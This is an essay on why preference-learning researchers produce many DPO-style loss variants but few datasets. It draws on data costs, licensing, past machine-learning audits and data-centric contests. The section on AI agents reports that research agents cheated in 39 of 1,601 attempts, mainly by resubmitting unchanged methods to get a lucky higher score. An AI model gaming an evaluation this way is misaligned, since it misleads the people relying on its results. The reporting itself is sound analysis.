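In the 2024 Interconnects post that counted TRL's losses, Lambert wrote that people should expect progress in a new academic field to feel "horizontal and expansive, rather than forward", because newcomers are making their first contributions. A DPO variant suits a first project because a student can derive it on paper and test it on a few GPUs. Education may also steer students toward algorithm work. Participants in Sambasivan's interviews said courses concentrate on models and use small, clean datasets, so graduates have little practice collecting data.

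Variants kept appearing as people gained experience, with many researchers moving from modifying DPO to modifying GRPO. Inexperience could still be the whole explanation if newcomers kept arriving, but experienced researchers may also find variants worthwhile. In 2024, Lambert advised studying fewer algorithms and datasets in more depth. He expected dataset work to set the best academics and open-source developers apart.

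Newcomers who want to buy human data face obstacles beyond the price of each label. In his textbook, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. It might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Vendors have a limited supply of workers and favor customers with large budgets or famous names, and buyers have to book weeks ahead for popular areas such as maths and coding. Buyers also need a working training pipeline before the first delivery, because the early batches are used to refine the instructions and often contain unusable data.

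Licensing makes this worse for academics. According to Lambert, data contracts often forbid the buyer by default from releasing the results openly. A university group could spend half a million dollars on labels and be unable to publish the dataset, but it could still publish a loss it had tested on those labels.

Many companies regard human preference data as an important advantage over competitors, so they have little reason to release it. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

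Secrecy also tends to direct academics towards algorithms, even when companies' real advantage is in their data. Academics can check a rumor about an algorithm by writing the code and running it, but they can't do the same for a private dataset. Lambert had heard in private conversations that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% on average, but didn't know which benchmarks the claims referred to. Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO partly to see whether PPO worked as well as people in industry said.

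Outputs from commercial models are a cheaper source of training data, but using them can carry legal risk. In 2024, Lambert's only reason for optimism about catching up with Meta's Llama 3 was that open developers could more readily use synthetic data without a serious threat of being sued by OpenAI or another provider. That suggests the risk deterred large companies more than academics. If so, licensing helps explain why academics publish few human datasets, but not why they would avoid synthetic ones.

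### The case for algorithm work

Some of the extra credit may be deserved. Hutchinson and colleagues supply part of the argument, although they want people to value data work more. They describe science as a search for general explanations and engineering as work on particular problems, and argue that Western culture has valued engineering less for this reason. They classify making datasets as engineering. A defender of algorithm work could accept the distinction between science and engineering and reply that general explanations are more useful to other researchers because they can apply them to models and data that don't exist yet.

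Research on losses has produced explanations that hold across datasets. Azar and colleagues' account of how DPO overfits applies to any dataset with one label per pair, and Gorbatovski and colleagues' proof about pairwise losses doesn't depend on the data. The finding that TuluDPO beats HelpSteer2 is about two datasets and a handful of models.

Preference data can also go out of date. Lambert explains that it works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A dataset collected for one generation of models may therefore suit the next less well, and data that a team can't use promptly often goes to waste.

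But findings about algorithms don't always carry over to new conditions either. In Li's experiments, the ranking of SFT and DPO reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Li also used five methods to train 1.5-billion-parameter models on GSM8K problems. Their scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on the harder MATH benchmark. SimPO moved from last place on GSM8K to second on MATH, but a score of about 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences on MATH are too small to rank the methods reliably.

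Data research can produce general explanations too. Both delta learning and the formula by Pan and colleagues for what DPO learns are meant to apply to any set of preference pairs. Some losses, such as DiscoPOP, which language models helped find by trial and error, come with very little explanation. It makes sense to give more credit for a general explanation, but that isn't a reason to favor losses over datasets in general.

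### Do AI agents change the costs?

AI agents can now do some of this research cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and excessive agreement with users, in small open models. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods and tested each one with about 30 minutes of training on a single GPU. They produced 1,601 methods in total.

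The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who could spend up to eight hours on each. Each agent cost about $4 an hour and each researcher $150. Excluding GPU time, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight. On all seven behaviors the researchers worked on, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

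Cheap agents may not produce many original losses, because they mostly used known methods. For excessive agreement, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on better answers it wrote itself. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. Chen and colleagues then ran two more agents that had to propose ideas another model rated as novel. The resulting method for power seeking did much better in a follow-up audit, but the one for excessive agreement did worse. Agents have clearly cut the cost of testing and adapting known methods, but the evidence that they can invent better ones is mixed.

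These experiments also provide some evidence that algorithms matter. Chen and colleagues restricted either the training objective or the data and concluded that the objective mattered more. Larger training sets also didn't improve scores. But the conclusion about the objective comes from restricting a single run, and the rules barred agents from training on the outputs of larger models, the kind of data that UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 relied on.

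In a further experiment, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, could change only the data. It had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested over 50 solutions. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that data work can also take little effort, at least when an automatic test gives quick feedback.

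PostTrainBench, a broader test of agents, gives each one a small pretrained model, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's scores on tests of maths, coding, health and other skills. According to *AI Agents Automate LLM Post-Training with Rapid Gains but Reward Hacking Risks*, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average from 7.5% to 23.2%, while versions tuned by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. *AI R&D Automation* puts the best later results at 25 to 28%. These figures come from brief summaries, and newer models have since overtaken the agents tested. The developers also had far more time and computing power, so the gap doesn't show how agents would compare with people on equal terms.

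Agents can also repeat the statistical mistakes that make new losses look good. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, much as a researcher might run several seeds and report only the best. As variants become easier to produce, reliable tests matter more. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods.

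If agents take over more of the search, human judgment will become a larger part of the cost of research. An hour of an agent's work currently costs about $4, which would buy four human preference labels at $1 each or less than half of one at $10. Agents can make synthetic datasets as cheaply as they test losses, but they don't lower the price of asking a person which answer is better.

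## Has machine learning made this shift before?

The argument over algorithms and data is much older than DPO. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) describes how two Microsoft researchers set out to improve a grammar checker. They considered modifying a standard learning algorithm, trying new ones or designing better features, but first they trained some existing algorithms on much more text.

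### A thousand times more text

The task was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right word, so a program can hide the word and use it as the label. Because these labels were free, Banko and Brill could collect a billion words, whereas earlier researchers had trained their systems on a million or less. They trained four simple algorithms on growing portions of this text and tested them on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy was still improving at a billion words, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in text.

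*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, compared five algorithms. The worst one, trained on about 20 million words, beat the best one trained on a million. Using about 20 times as much text therefore helped more than switching from the worst algorithm to the best.

The algorithms' ranking also changed with more data. A very simple algorithm, which just counts which words appear next to each other, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. So the choice of algorithm still mattered, but the best choice depended on the amount of data. The simple algorithm may have fallen behind because of its features rather than its learning rule, since it looked only at the words immediately before and after the gap, while the others used a wider window. Banko and Brill also ran all the algorithms without tuning.

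They then looked at the errors that one algorithm still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of these errors, an informative nearby word had never appeared in the training text, so more text could help. In another 42%, the nearby words weren't enough to settle the answer, and the algorithm needed better features.

Most tasks don't come with free labels, so Banko and Brill also tried labels from a model. They trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labeled words, had them label more text, and added only the examples on which all ten agreed. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words of such text, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. When they kept every machine label in the 500 million words, accuracy was 76.0%. Correct labels for the full billion words gave 98.8%. Filtering mattered more than quantity in this experiment, which is closer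 to preference learning, where a model often supplies the labels.

Banko and Brill urged researchers to spend less time comparing algorithms on small datasets. They complained that the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text first released in 1992, was still the standard training set for several tasks. Sixteen years after their complaint, researchers were still using text from it to compare language models.

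### Old methods with equal tuning

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested whether two newer language model architectures really beat the LSTM, a design from 1997. These were the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, which another team had found with an automated search. Melis and colleagues gave each architecture the same number of parameters and used the same automatic tuner, which took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

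The scores below are perplexities for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Architecture | Penn Treebank, earlier papers | Penn Treebank, equal tuning | WikiText-2, equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |

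The LSTM came last in the earlier papers but first with equal tuning, because it improved by 10.7 points and the other two models improved by only 3 to 4. Melis and colleagues suspect that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it well, which is hard to avoid while developing a method.

They describe the three architectures as closely matched on all their datasets. This overstates the match on WikiText-2, where the LSTM led the RHN by nearly 10 points and a difference of 1 point was reliable. But tuning mattered just as much as architecture there. A single-layer LSTM with the best settings for Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on WikiText-2, compared with 65.9 after tuning on WikiText-2.

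A similar audit of image generation appeared the same year. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones, and researchers had proposed many losses for training the pair. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven of these losses in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, using nearly the same architecture throughout. For each loss and dataset, they tried 100 combinations of settings, then retrained the best one 50 times. They scored the images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images differ from real ones in the features that an image classifier extracts, so lower is again better.

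| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax GAN (2014) | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating GAN (2014) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN (2017) | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty (2017) | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that no loss consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, which dates from the first GAN paper, but their own table is less clear. The Wasserstein GAN tied with it on MNIST's handwritten digits and beat it on the other three datasets, by far more than the variation between 50 runs can explain. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty nearly halved the non-saturating GAN's FID.

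The study's better-supported finding is that a weaker loss with many tuning trials can beat a stronger one with few, so a paper that reports only its best score gives little evidence about the loss. Good settings for the non-saturating GAN also carried over from one dataset to another, while those for the Wasserstein GAN often didn't. Li compared the results for 20 DPO variants to this study, which doesn't show that the loss is unimportant either.

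The audit closest to preference learning is from metric learning, which trains a model to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. Like DPO, many of its losses learn from pairs. The oldest, the contrastive loss from 2006, pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart until the distance between them passes a threshold. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested it against a dozen other losses on three image datasets. Each loss got 50 rounds of automatic tuning on data separate from the test set, followed by ten final runs.

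Many papers had reported scores more than twice as high as the contrastive loss's. In the retest, the contrastive loss had the highest accuracy of any loss tested on CUB200, a set of bird photographs. For 68.1% of images, the nearest other image showed the same species. The best newer losses beat it by 3.7 points on photographs of cars and 3.1 points on photographs of products, which are relative gains of less than 5%.

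Musgrave and colleagues traced much of the exaggeration to weak baselines. Some of the low scores seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code would have used only 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images. It also set the margin for the triplet loss, another classic, to 1, although the best value is usually about 0.1. Later papers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the old losses. Preference learning has had similar trouble with poorly tuned DPO baselines.

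Other papers had changed the underlying network along with the loss. Before any metric learning, a network some researchers used scored 41.1% on CUB200, and a newer one scored 51.1%. That 10-point difference is twice the spread between the best and worst losses in the retest.

These audits support only part of the case for data work. They show that tuning and network choice can outweigh the differences between losses, but none of them varied the quality of the training data, so they don't show that better data would have done more. They could also test only the methods that existed at the time. In June 2017, a month before Melis and colleagues posted their paper, other Google researchers introduced the Transformer, which soon replaced the LSTM in language modeling. Diffusion models later overtook GANs at generating images. An audit of DPO variants has the same limitation. It can show that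 the known variants are nearly equal, but a very different method could still be much better.

It is also unclear whether audits change what researchers do. By 2020, Musgrave and colleagues could already cite similar audits of research on image classification, network pruning, information retrieval and recommender systems.

### The data-centric AI campaign

In March 2021, Andrew Ng, a former head of AI teams at Google and Baidu, began to promote what he called data-centric AI. Researchers usually download a dataset and try to improve the model. Ng proposed keeping the model fixed and improving the data. Ng's *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (2021) describes a steel plant that wanted to detect 39 kinds of defect in steel sheets. Its system was 76% accurate, and the plant wanted 90%. Several teams spent months changing the model without improving its accuracy. Then an engineer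 from Ng's company, Landing AI, worked on the data and got above 90% in about two weeks. 1Cademy's *Comparison of Improvements to Code and to Data* (2021) reports a gain of 16.9 percentage points.

Ng's example of the labeling problem is a defect in which specks of lubricant land on the steel. Two labelers drew boxes around the specks in different ways. Both ways were reasonable, but the inconsistency made the defect harder for the model to learn. Fixing it can't explain much of the improvement, because only about 30 of roughly 10,000 images, or 0.3%, had this defect. Even if the plant calculated accuracy separately for each of the 39 kinds of defect and averaged the results, one kind could add at most 2.6 percentage points. The engineer must have fixed a good deal more that the talk doesn't describe.

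The model may also have changed. Landing AI's *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021), which appears to describe the same project, gives the old system's accuracy as 70% to 80% and reports that the company's team built a new deep learning model that was 93% accurate. The team spent less than 10% of its time on the model, so most of the work went into data, but comparing the old system with the new one doesn't isolate the effect of that work.

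Ng mentions two other successes, with solar panels and another kind of surface inspection. A few cases are weak evidence when a company picks them to promote its own software, because nobody hears about the projects where relabeling failed. Ng gave the talk at an event run by Scale AI, which sells labeled data.

Ng's theoretical argument is more convincing. If a fixed rule determines every label, a model's error can shrink in proportion to $1/M$, where $M$ is the number of examples. If the labels are noisy, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so cutting that part to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples instead of ten times as many. This makes consistent labels especially valuable when data are scarce, and Ng reports good results from as few as 50 images. At consumer internet companies with 100 million images, Ng found that the noise could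 average out.

Working on data also made economic sense. Ng told MIT Sloan that every factory makes something different and may need its own model, and that nobody could hire 10,000 machine learning engineers to build them all. If every factory can download the same good model for free, its own images are the main thing left to improve.

Other researchers were reaching similar conclusions. *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data-Centric AI*, by Stanford's Hazy Research group, argues that most progress on benchmarks after 2017 came from better ways of feeding data to models. It roughly estimates that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, improved accuracy by ten points, while better models improved it by a few tenths of a point. But augmentation also falls between algorithm work and data work, because someone has to invent the rule that alters the examples.

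### A conference track for data

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, opened a Datasets and Benchmarks Track in 2021. The organizers said they did so because work on datasets, benchmarks and evaluation often fell outside traditional papers about algorithms. The track received 1,820 submissions in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025.

Recognition for data work has grown, but mostly for data that test models. Of the papers accepted in 2025, 84% introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or an evaluation. A researcher with a better set of preference pairs for training has a place to submit it, but will be in a minority there.

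A separate track hasn't changed every reviewer's preferences either. In a 2025 survey of 851 authors, a quarter thought review quality needed to improve. One of their complaints was that reviewers cared more about new methods than practical impact, even in a track meant for papers without new methods.

NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks Track the Evaluations and Datasets Track for 2026. It says that evaluation now comes first and that datasets are no longer "endpoints in themselves". Training data, data generators and reinforcement learning environments remain eligible, but authors have to explain which claims a dataset supports and under what assumptions. This requirement makes sense for preference data, whose value depends on the model and the loss. It also means that the main venue for datasets now judges them partly by what they contribute to evaluation.

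### Contests with a fixed recipe

A contest can reward data work directly by giving everyone the same model and training code. Ng ran an early one in 2021. Entrants received 2,880 images of handwritten Roman numerals and could correct, remove or add images, up to a total of 10,000. The organizers then trained a shortened version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on each entry. *Congrats to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!* (Ng, 2021) reports that 489 individuals and teams submitted 2,458 datasets. Training on the original data gave 64.4% accuracy, and the top three entries scored between 86.0% and 86.4%.

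Better data clearly helped a great deal, but the top three entries were as hard to tell apart as the better DPO variants. With 2,420 test images, a score of 86% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is larger than the gap between first and third place. The contest also couldn't compare data work with algorithm work, because it allowed only data work.

DataComp, a contest launched in 2023, used the same idea on a much larger scale. Entrants choose the training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They select from 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web or bring their own, and the organizers fix the model, the training code and the amount of compute. The contest has four sizes, so a group with few GPUs can enter. The organizers' own best selection kept 1.4 billion pairs. A model trained on it recognized 79.2% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, without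 any training on ImageNet. OpenAI's original CLIP model, with the same architecture and compute, scored 75.5%.

CLIP's loss is a version of NT-Xent, one of the losses that Musgrave and colleagues retested. NT-Xent ranked sixth of 14 on the bird photographs, so DataComp's improvement came from better data with an ordinary loss.

DataComp-LM did the same for language model pretraining in 2024, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text and 53 tests. The most useful step was using a small classifier to pick out text that resembled good answers to instructions and questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected data scored 64% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That was 6.6 points more than the previous best model with open data, and training took 40% less compute. The two models also had different training recipes, so this comparison is less controlled than comparisons between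 entries in the contest.

Post-training has no equally prominent equivalent. The nearest seems to be FT-Data Ranker, a contest Alibaba ran in 2023. Entrants cleaned and filtered a set of SFT examples, while the organizers kept the models and training fixed. There doesn't seem to be a comparable contest for preference pairs. Djuhera and colleagues also varied the data and kept the training fixed when they compared five datasets using one DPO recipe, but their comparison had no outside entrants.

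A contest for preference data would be harder to design than DataComp. The Tülu 3 team found that a dataset's value can depend on the learning rate, and Geng and colleagues found that it can depend on the loss. The organizers could address both problems by testing every entry with two losses and a few learning rates, then counting the best result for each loss. They would also have to decide whether entrants may sample responses from the model that the contest trains. If they allow this, an entry would be a procedure for generating data rather than a fixed dataset, and designing such a procedure is close to algorithm work.

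### How preference learning differs

Where effort did move towards data, cost and rewards explain the shift better than any experiment does. Banko and Brill could collect a billion labeled words because the labels were free. Pretraining later extended this approach to language as a whole, since the next word in a text is always available as a label. Ng's clients had free models and unusual images. NeurIPS offered dataset papers a place in its proceedings, and DataComp gave entrants a shared data pool, free code and a ranking. The audits gave researchers good reasons to distrust new losses, but they didn't make datasets cheaper to build or more useful for a career.

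Preference learning meets some of these conditions, since code for the losses is free to download and AI labels are cheap. In other ways it is a less favorable case.

One difficulty is measuring data quality. When labelers disagree, Ng advises picking a standard, such as counting scratches longer than 2.5 millimeters as defects, because almost any standard is better than none. That works if the exact threshold matters little to the factory. OpenAI's labelers often disagreed too, but some of their disagreement was presumably about what makes an answer good. A rule such as "prefer the shorter answer" would make the labels consistent, but it would also train the model to give shorter answers. A team also cannot easily check whether its cleaned data are better, because chat benchmarks rely on judge models that have their own biases.

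A preference pair also tends to work best for training models similar to those that wrote its responses, whereas photographs and newspaper articles are equally useful whichever model is trained on them. A preference dataset is therefore less likely than ImageNet or the Penn Treebank to stay useful for decades, which weakens the case for building one as a permanent public resource.

The best human data are also private, whereas anyone can download DataComp's images and captions from the web. A public contest would have to rely mainly on AI labels, so it might reward entrants for matching a judge model's ratings rather than for learning what people want.

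Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is closer to what Banko and Brill did in 2001. Once someone has written a maths problem and its answer, a checker can label any number of attempts at almost no cost, and the labels stay valid for later models. Researchers could run a contest in which entrants supply problems and the organizers train one model on each entry with the same GRPO recipe. They would need fresh test problems to guard against memorization and a way to catch faulty checkers, but they wouldn't have to decide what people prefer.
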